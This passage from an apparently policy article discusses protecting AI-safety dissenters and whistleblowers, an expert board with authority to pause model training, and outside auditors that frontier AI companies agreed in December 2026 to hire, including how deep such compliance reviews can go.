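The board would consist of technical experts, and Congress would give it binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. If the president could dismiss its members at will, one who wanted to move faster could replace them for repeatedly extending a pause. Project leaders could put similar pressure on the dissent panel if they controlled the auditors' jobs. Fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct, would give both groups some protection.

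Secrecy could also defeat the dissent procedure, because an objector reassigned from a classified project might lose access to the evidence and have no lawful way to tell the press. Her legal protection is also uncertain, since the Office of Special Counsel considers it "untested" whether whistleblower law covers the use of dissent channels. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress could protect these channels explicitly. Congress could also protect people who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, since few people could prove in advance that an AI system posed a specific danger.

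### Outside auditors by 31 December

The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Jan Leike's experience at OpenAI suggests that having a safety team does not guarantee that anyone will answer its members' objections. An auditor could check whether anyone does, depending on what the company hires it to examine. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes several levels of review. At the lowest level, a large accounting firm looks at documents such as published policies and organisation charts. The firm could confirm that a reporting channel exists without learning whether it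 works. A more ambitious review adds internal reports and interviews with staff, who may reveal problems they have not shared with senior managers. The most thorough review also covers technical systems.

Interviews help only if people speak freely, and Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves. At Hanford, managers escorted staff to their interviews, and managers elsewhere should at least avoid doing that. AI researchers also need to know what they may tell an auditor. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had asked the company to set this out clearly.

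These reviews check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. A company that never promised to answer objections could ignore all of them and still pass. The January standards could close this gap by requiring companies to give a written decision, with reasons, on every serious safety objection by a set deadline. An auditor could then pick ten objections at random, read the decisions and find out where the objectors work now.
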